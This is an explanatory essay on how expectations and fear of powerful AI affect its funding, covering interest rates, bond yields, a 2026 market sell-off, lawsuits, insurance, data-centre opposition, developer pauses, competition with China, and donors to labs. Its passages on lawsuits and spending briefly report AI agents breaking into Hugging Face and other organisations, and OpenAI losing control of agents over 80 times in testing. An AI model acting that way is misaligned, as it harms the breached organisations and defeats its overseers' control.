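The real interest rate is the interest a saver earns after subtracting inflation. In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this rate should rise if people expect powerful AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. They developed the argument in a November 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to soon make everyone much richer, because they will have plenty later, or if they expect it to soon kill everyone. Borrowers must then offer higher interest to get people to lend.

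In a simplified form, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg + δ.

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of their spending, θ measures how much they dislike spending less in some years than in others, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. In the table, ρ is set at 1 per cent and θ at 1.

| What people expect | Growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
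| Ordinary growth, no risk | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, 10% risk over ten years | 2% | about 1% | about 4% |
| Ordinary growth, 50% risk over ten years | 2% | about 7% | about 10% |
| Very fast growth, no risk | 10% | 0% | 11% |

Real interest rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They thought either such AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who believed markets were underestimating it could bet that interest rates would rise. The bet could make money before any catastrophe, as soon as other investors became worried too.

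Under this theory, interest rates would rise unmistakably if investors expected explosive growth or near-certain extinction. But a 10 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, which most people would consider terrifying, would add only about one percentage point. Inflation, government borrowing and central banks' decisions can easily move rates that much. So low rates are evidence that most investors don't expect AI to transform the world soon, but they don't show that investors dismiss the danger.

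Critics have also questioned whether people would behave as the theory assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth came mainly as new goods that nobody can buy yet, such as treatments that add decades to life, people might save more to afford them. Others may keep saving because they could survive. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of doom and spends everything would have a very unpleasant old age if the doom didn't happen.

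### Bond yields when new models come out

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how yields on US government bonds changed when investors learned something new about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it matures. When investors want a bond more, its price rises and its yield falls.

The first version of their study covered 15 releases of major models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Under the theory of Chow and colleagues, a release that made powerful AI seem closer should have raised long-term yields. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* (2025) reports that yields instead fell, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points for bonds of 10, 20 and 30 years. A fall of that size adds about 3 per cent to the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything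 at the end. Yields stayed lower for weeks, including on inflation-protected bonds, so investors were not simply expecting lower inflation.

The 2025 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* used a standard model to interpret the result. The model implied that investors had lowered their forecasts of economic growth, or had come to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, were less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth did not seem to be the cause.

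Fifteen releases is a small sample. Suppose yields move by 0.2 percentage points in a typical fortnight for unrelated reasons. Averaging over 15 independent fortnights reduces this noise to 0.2/√15, or about 0.05 points. With 30 releases, the noise falls to about 0.04 points, and an average drop of 0.1 becomes harder to explain as luck. This assumes that the releases are independent of one another and of other economic news, which is doubtful when rival laboratories launch models in the same week.

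The July 2026 version by Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 releases by four laboratories from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields still fell, and the drop was unlikely to be due to luck, according to statistical tests the economists chose because they work for small samples. Most of the drop came around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi now suggest that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

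That makes it harder to explain with the standard theory why investors would accept less interest if they are learning that AI is progressing faster. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes this as a puzzle.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2 per cent to 11 per cent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent. Maresca's model includes different kinds of people, while the simpler theory treats everyone as one average person who gets richer. Someone who expects to lose their wages has good reason to save more, even in a booming economy.

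In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economist Howard Kung and two co-authors also argue that falling yields need not mean that investors expect less growth. For example, faster growth would raise tax revenue, which could make government bonds safer and more attractive.

Lower yields could therefore mean that investors expect less from AI, or that they expect a lot from it and worry about who will benefit. Neither would necessarily make them stop funding it. A worker who fears losing their job to AI might buy government bonds for safety, but might also buy shares in an AI company, which would probably gain if their fear came true.

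## How could fear of AI still reduce funding?

Fear of AI can reduce funding when it leads to something that costs funders money, such as a strict law, a lost lawsuit or a refused building permit, though even these don't always reduce spending.

Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on a data centre in Texas in 2027. If Texas delays the project, the company may spend the same money a year later, and if Texas rejects it, the company may build in Ohio instead. AI development gets less money only if the company builds something smaller or gives up, although a long enough delay can have nearly the same effect.

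### The election of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their candidates had promised tighter control of AI and data centres. Nam reported in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that share prices rose the next day because investors were relieved to have a clear result. Investors changed their minds on Thursday 5 November. Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that the Nasdaq Composite fell about 5.5 per cent that day and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4 per cent, their worst day since April 2025.

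Estimates of the loss range from just over $2 trillion to $3.2 trillion, the figure in HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off*. They differ at least partly because some cover only technology shares and others cover the whole stock market.

Congress had not passed any new restrictions. Congressional Democrats wanted independent tests of AI systems and protection for households from rising electricity costs, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development, IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) reported. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, and President Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats could have at most 56.

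A 5.5 per cent fall would still make sense if a strict law would cut the value of technology companies by 30 per cent and investors had raised their estimate of the chance of such a law by about 18 percentage points.

The election was probably not the only cause. Technology shares had been falling since early October, and CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* attributed the decline to companies' borrowing to build data centres. The chip maker Qualcomm had also just reported weak results.

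On Friday the Nasdaq regained less than a fifth of what it had lost on Thursday. Within a week, though, the wider market had nearly recovered, according to Choe's *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026). The Nasdaq then lost about 10 per cent in the week ending 20 November. IBTimes Australia's *Nasdaq Rockets 7% in Massive Tech Rebound* attributes that fall to debt, questions about regulation and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company soon reinstated.

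Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in September. Investors around the world sold AI and chip shares after Dario Amodei called for slower development, but chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). In both months, investors worried that companies might build less.

Borrowing costs affect funding more than a one-day fall in share prices does. By 25 November the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had risen to almost 18 per cent. A company borrowing $10 billion at that rate would pay almost $1.8 billion a year in interest. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* attributes the rise mainly to heavy debt and uncertain returns, and says the election added to those worries. Fear of AI may therefore account for some of the higher cost, but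 how much is unknown.

### Lawsuits

A developer that caused a catastrophe could not pay for most of the damage, as calculated earlier. A court can act sooner by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The injunction would ban each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The groups are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

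The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Private plaintiffs can use the law only if they have lost money or property, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harm from AI, as National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reported. A day after they sued, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

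The companies could keep selling their existing models under such an order, so customers' money would still come in. But they would have little reason to spend it on training. Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its computing money on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

The complaint quotes the companies' executives and one of Anthropic's filings to investors on the dangers of AI. Warnings that protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits may therefore help other people sue it.

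California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He accuses it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance (roughly, an activity that harms a whole community). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

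Bonta also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations he sued, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI took in about every eight minutes in the second quarter. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each organisation would owe $2.5 billion. A strict injunction would probably cost OpenAI more than $400,000.

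California has a financial reason to be careful, because a court order that stopped investment in its AI companies would cost the state money. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that these companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

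Other states want to restrict OpenAI too. Florida sued it in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight states sued in October, seeking to stop OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless the company can ensure that the AI shares human values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, so enforcing the condition literally would ban the work.

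### Insurance

Insurance can turn a possible future disaster into a yearly bill. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year to cover its average claims. If the chance rose to 1 in 100, the insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion. The developer would pay for its risks even in years when nothing went wrong, and it could save money by being more careful.

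This only works if insurers are willing to sell the cover. According to Athrappully's account of the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic warned in a filing of 10 November that the damage from an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Insurers are also becoming wary of covering ordinary accidents. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A business that can't insure itself against an AI agent's mistakes may buy less AI or accept the risk.

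A lack of insurance stops a project only if the law or a lender requires cover. Lenders usually want a data centre insured against fire, but that is much easier to arrange than cover for a model that escapes human control. Investors seem to have accepted this gap in cover, since Anthropic completed its record share sale within two weeks of the warning.

Governments can also take on some of the risk. Private insurers would not cover a major nuclear accident in full, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised public compensation. A government that wanted more AI could make developers a similar offer, which would give them less reason to be careful.

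Lenders buy insurance to protect their own money in case a company fails to repay its debts. The cost of this insurance rose sharply in November 2026, and Reuters reported record prices for cover on Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

### Local opposition to data centres

Mollman reported that voters in ten states decided on 41 measures about data centres on election day, and in all but one they supported some restriction or ban. They worried mainly about electricity and water use, utility bills, the environment and the incentives that developers receive. Much of this opposition would exist even if nobody feared superintelligence, but a refused permit affects a funder in the same way whatever the reason for the opposition.

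Texas could matter most. The bank Wells Fargo estimates that 27 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States is there. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor, promised to immediately stop approving new data centres until the state had protections for its electricity and water. Projects that already have approval might not be affected. If the halt covered everything planned in Texas and developers moved half of it to other states, about 13.5 per cent of the country's planned capacity would be delayed.

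The analysts in HeadTopics' report on the sell-off expected delays, higher costs and some projects moving to friendlier states, but they did not expect building to stop. One of them said the same about Virginia, where a three-year halt to new approvals was proposed before the election.

Moving a data centre is easy only if another place has enough electricity. Investing News Network reports that a power shortage was already slowing construction. If the friendlier states run short too, developers that planned to move will have to wait.

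Companies may be able to buy local support. In October Trump suggested that they pay a "dividend" to communities or residents. Paying $1,000 a year to each of 20,000 households would cost $20 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion data centre. That would be a cheap way to avoid a long delay, though money might not satisfy people worried about their water supply.

The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, told Mollman that it was committed to further expansion. It did not say whether any company was reconsidering or delaying projects.

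### When developers pause

Developers can also decide to slow down before a court or government makes them. In September OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. Anthropic later delayed training its next frontier model. On 30 November the leaders of both companies cited these pauses when they called for stricter safety rules, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

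A short pause in training saves a developer little money. Suppose it pays $1 billion a month for computing and uses $600 million of that for training. A two-month pause frees computing worth $1.2 billion, but the developer still owes its suppliers $2 billion, because contracts like Anthropic's require payment whether or not the developer uses the computing. It can use the freed computing to serve customers or study why its models misbehave.

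Money may move to safety research without total funding falling. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was investing "significantly more" in ways to intervene quickly when its models misbehave. But if a developer paused for a year or more, the total would probably fall, because the developer would order less computing for the future.

Employees could force such a pause. Few people know how to train frontier models, so a company whose researchers refused to work could not quickly replace them, however much money it had. One researcher's resignation, like the one at Anthropic in September, has much less effect.

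Companies that slow down together may be breaking the law. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers. Such agreements are suspect under competition law because rivals could use them to give customers less for the same price. In November, a federal judge refused SpaceX's request to separate its part of the case, Mathur-Ashton reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026).

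The four developers therefore face one lawsuit for allegedly slowing down and another for refusing to stop. Congress could resolve this conflict by letting companies coordinate on safety or by setting limits for all of them.

### The argument from competition with China

The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears the United States would lose ground to China, Hindustan Times reported. Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI, and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings. The administration's fear is Vinge's old argument applied to China. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones could catch up, and the world might be no safer.

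Chinese developers are close enough for the worry to be reasonable. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its cheap Kimi K3 model in July 2026, investors sold American AI shares, much as they had after DeepSeek's release in 2025.

But most of the money freed by an American pause would not go to China. Private investment in AI was about 12 times as large in the United States as in China in 2024, and the American government already limits its citizens' investment in Chinese AI. Much of the money would probably stay in the United States and pay for more specialised AI, data centres for existing models or something unrelated to AI. It could also follow American developers to friendly countries in Europe or the Persian Gulf, unless the law covered their work abroad.

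A country in the lead can also slow down a little without losing its lead. If American developers are 12 months ahead and pause for three, they are still nine months ahead, as long as the pause does not help their rivals speed up. This reply gets weaker as the lead shrinks. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn from American models, but nobody knows how much they depend on those models.

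If neither country can control a superintelligent machine, neither gains much by building one first. China's government has at least said that it wants common rules, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Such a proposal is easy to make and would not commit China to stopping anything, so a real agreement would need a way to check that each side was keeping to it.

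Satellite images, electricity use and chip makers' sales records would help inspectors find large groups of advanced chips. To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors might need access to records inside the data centre. Those records could reveal military secrets as well as the commercial secrets that concerned Bill Joy.

The limits would also have to become stricter over time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that use more than 100,000 chips for three months. If better methods halve the necessary computing every year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 12,500 chips, which would be much easier to hide.

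### Effects on spending so far

Companies' spending on data centres and chips kept growing through the summer of 2026, when AI agents were breaking into real organisations. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest reported quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). They spent this money before the election, so the figures can't show how the result affected investment.

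Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027, while Microsoft has slightly reduced its forecast for 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to spend more. PYMNTS presents the survey results as doubt about whether the investment will pay off.

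Customers seemed more committed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. But they answered between May and July, mostly before the summer's break-ins became public.

The table ranks the ways fear can affect funding, starting with the one that has the best evidence of having changed how companies use their money.

| Cause | What had happened by early December 2026 | Most likely effect on spending |
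|---|---|---|
| Developers' own pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic postponed training | short delay, more money for safety research |
| Local limits on data centres | voters supported restrictions in 40 of 41 measures | delay and relocation |
| National law | investors expected stricter rules, but Congress had passed no comprehensive law | delay, or a reduction if the rules are strict |
| Lawsuits | several states and non-profits were asking for injunctions | reduction if a court bars new models |
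| Insurance | some insurers could exclude AI, and Anthropic warned of gaps | higher costs |
| International agreement | no agreement limited frontier training | reduction if both sides comply |

The evidence for the top two causes is still modest. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own pauses, and the votes on data centres are too recent to show how many projects will move or shrink. The ranking would change if it measured how much money each cause could eventually stop. An injunction against all five companies, or a treaty that both sides could verify, would probably reduce spending far more than a two-month pause, but a judge would first have to grant the injunction, and two governments would have to agree to the treaty.

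## Why do some wealthy donors fund both capabilities and safety research?

Several people who funded early research on AI's dangers also helped start the companies that now build the most capable AI. Some hoped to influence those companies from inside, or to help a careful developer get ahead of careless ones. Others wanted profits to give away, or expected AI to do far more good than harm.

### From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind

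Capabilities and safety research shared a small group of backers from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI, but he later turned its focus to the dangers of such AI. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of its main donors. In 2006 he helped it start the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and other future technologies. He gave the institute $125,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an analysis of its tax filings.

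The institute also paid for capabilities research. In 2008 it and a company called Novamente provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Novamente's founder, Ben Goertzel (2010), recalls that this money was instrumental in getting OpenCog started, but doesn't give the amount. He held the title of director of research at the institute, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

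The arrangement faded after the institute changed leaders and decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. By 2010 many people around the institute believed that anyone who built AGI without first proving it safe would probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel thought such a proof was probably impossible. He wanted to build simple AGI systems, study how they behaved and work out their ethics from experience.

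Shane Legg, another AI researcher who knew the institute, proposed a compromise in a 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*. He thought the institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, which he compared to betting on one heavily restrained horse. He suggested a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams and replace those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

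Legg's plan needs a parent that can tell when a team is getting close and can make it change course. It also needs time. If making a design safe takes two years and an outside rival is six months behind, the rival will catch up long before the work is finished.

In 2010, Shane Legg founded DeepMind, an AGI company, in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel through that year's Singularity Summit, a conference organised by people who feared AGI. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first large investor, reportedly putting in about £1.4 million.

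### The donors' record

The table lists the main payments by five donors or couples. If a round had several investors and their individual shares are not public, the table gives the total for the round.

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount | Gift or investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | 2007 | $125,000 | gift |
| Thiel's Founders Fund | DeepMind | about 2010 | about £1.4 million | investment |
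| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | before 2014 | unknown, for about 1% of the company | investment |
| Jaan Tallinn | OpenAI | 2018 | unknown | gift |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | 2021 | part of $124 million | investment |
| Tallinn and others | safety and related groups, through one fund | 2024 | $41 million | gifts |
| Elon Musk | DeepMind | before 2014 | reportedly $5 million | investment |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million | gift |
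| Elon Musk | OpenAI | from 2015 | about $38 million to $45 million | gift |
| Elon Musk | xAI | from 2023 | unknown | investment |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Vicarious | 2012 | part of $15 million | investment |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | gift, with a board seat |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | gift |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | 2021 | part of $124 million | investment |
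| Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | safety and other causes | first half of 2022 | about $132 million | mostly gifts |
| Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | 2022 | $500 million | investment |

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune at Skype, was at first sceptical about AI risk. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he changed his mind in March 2009 during a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and joined DeepMind's board. Semafor reports that he offered to support OpenAI's safety research but never put money in, while OpenAI (2018) named him among its new donors. OpenAI's list is probably the better evidence, and Semafor may have meant only that he never invested.

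Tallinn has also made gifts to companies. Fortune (2020) reported that in 2020 he gave 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether to Faculty AI, a London firm in which he had already invested. The money was for safety research on present-day problems such as algorithmic bias and privacy, although Tallinn is known for worrying about human extinction.

Elon Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous, and that he did not expect to make money from it. His $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 paid for most of a programme that gave about $7 million to 37 research projects that summer. He then helped to found OpenAI.

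The size of Musk's gifts to OpenAI is disputed. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he urged his co-founders to announce $1 billion in commitments and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk once said he had given about $100 million, but his lawyers later put the figure at about $38 million.

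Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends most of the foundation's grants. In August 2012 a separate investment firm led the $15 million round for Vicarious that alarmed people on the LessWrong forum. Good Ventures (2012) announced that the firm would give all its earnings to the foundation. Moskovitz also joined Vicarious's board, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012).

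Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the Future Fund in February 2022 to reduce threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI. Two months later he led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, and his companies supplied $500 million of it in exchange for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

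### Influence at DeepMind

Tallinn hoped that an investor who cared about the danger could influence a company from inside. At DeepMind, outside investors had that chance for only about three years. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, which made Tallinn's 1 per cent worth about £4 million. Musk and a partner at Founders Fund tried to organise a rival offer because Musk did not want Google to control the technology, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of him, but DeepMind's founders chose Google.

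They did ask for safety terms. The contract is secret, but press reports at the time said Google had agreed to create an ethics board, and Hassabis later said the terms ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a separate agreement would put this board in control of any AGI DeepMind built.

By later accounts the board met once, in August 2015, and Musk attended. A few months later he helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. In 2025 Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance from its published company-wide principles.

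DeepMind's founders may have obtained better terms than the founders of any other start-up would have in their position. But once the investors had sold their shares, nobody outside Google had both a reason and the legal power to enforce those terms, such as by making the ethics board meet.

### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger gift of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with another board member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was capabilities research, so the gift presumably paid for a good deal of it.

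Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit of its funding to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the work the money would support. It reasoned that its AI grants would matter most if AI changed the world within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important and more influential than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that OpenAI would make safety research more respectable and employ people who wanted to do it.

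Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Such ties can help a donor understand what is happening inside a laboratory, but they also make it harder to judge the laboratory impartially.

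Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined, according to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an eighth as much over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). Hoffman considered the OpenAI grant nominal for its recipient and suspected that OpenAI's real gain was the approval of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously.

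That argument looks weaker now that more is known about OpenAI's early finances. The $30 million grant would have been small next to the promised $1 billion, but donors gave OpenAI only somewhat over $130 million before it began taking investors' money, so the grant was more than a fifth of what it received. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so the grant's $10 million a year could pay for about a third of its work.

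It is harder to tell whether the grant sped up AI. In an online discussion years later, Moskovitz argued that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors a little earlier, or its other donors would have given more. He doubted the partnership had sped up progress and hoped it had slowed it.

A critic in the same discussion compared the research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. With $100 million from other donors, a laboratory has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such result. Another $30 million raises this to 73 per cent. Moskovitz, who knew the business much better than his critic, replied that real laboratories raise money on a series of smaller successes, as he had seen at Vicarious. But even on his account, the money gave OpenAI more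 time before it needed investors, which was presumably useful.

### What the board seat could prevent

After Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, it had four members, including Karnofsky. OpenAI said Musk was leaving to avoid a conflict with his car company, Tesla, and would keep donating. Emails made public later showed that he had also wanted control of OpenAI and failed to get it.

Karnofsky's single vote could not block anything, but he could argue, ask questions and see what OpenAI was doing. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky made sure the other leaders spent time on safety and governance. Moskovitz added that it is generally hard to show what difference one director makes, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally reveal. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes she was not free to describe, a claim that outsiders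 have no way to check.

OpenAI's publicly known decisions favoured faster development, or at least did not slow it down. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created a profit-making company in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He may have thought those decisions reasonable, since the non-profit board still controlled the new company. Open Philanthropy had planned to decide after three years whether to renew the grant, and it has announced no renewal.

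Karnofsky's connections had helped bring about the partnership, but he had to leave the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year, but not as the donor's representative. She has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter.

The board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors could legally remove him, but they could not keep the staff or replace Microsoft's computers and money.

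Musk's larger gifts gave him no more control. They came without shares, so he had no shareholder vote and no claim on OpenAI's later value. He sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose and lost, as Semafor notes.

At least one person involved in the 2017 grant, Christiano, has a formal role at OpenAI again. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that has authority over the company, has appointed him to its board and to the committee that governs safety across OpenAI. The appointment came long after the grant ended and after he had worked on AI safety for the US government, and nothing suggests that the grant and the appointment were connected.

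### Influence at Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in May 2021. In April 2026, he told the physicist Steve Hsu on Hsu's podcast *Manifold* that he had turned down a board seat because it would have conflicted with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He had argued for giving the seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy.

Two years later Anthropic declined to sign the institute's pause letter. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Semafor that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn, whose philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn’t care", was disappointed and said, "Plan A failed." He complained that people in AI were privately worried but publicly avoided any step that would deal with the problem. He still thought Anthropic much more careful than the other laboratories he had seen,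 but he was not sure that anybody should be doing such work.

Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Tallinn said he had played no direct part. He said the board had grown, each backer had less say, and events moved too quickly to follow from outside the city. He added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

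Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, had little influence over the company five years later. Early investors may still have mattered by affecting the choice of its first employees or directors. But the two rounds led by Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried supplied $704 million, only half of 1 per cent of what Anthropic had raised by September 2026.

### A more careful developer

A donor who believes somebody will build AGI anyway may prefer to help the most careful team build it first. Altman made this case to Musk in a May 2015 email, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

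According to Tallinn, Hassabis similarly hoped that DeepMind could build a comfortable lead, stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn thinks this became impossible after OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because people and ideas move between the companies so easily that none gets far ahead.

The same reasoning produced several of those rivals. Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Musk started xAI after deciding he could trust neither Google nor OpenAI. Each founder could believe the world needed one more careful developer, but by starting competing companies they created the race they feared.

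A hypothetical example shows when funding a more careful newcomer reduces the risk from AI. Suppose the existing developers would build AGI with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a donor funds a newcomer that would run a 10 per cent risk and has a one in three chance of building it first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to about 17 per cent. But more competition may make all the developers hurry. If that raises both risks by a fifth, to 24 and 12 per cent, the overall risk returns to 20 per cent, and any larger increase leaves the world worse off than it would have been without the newcomer.

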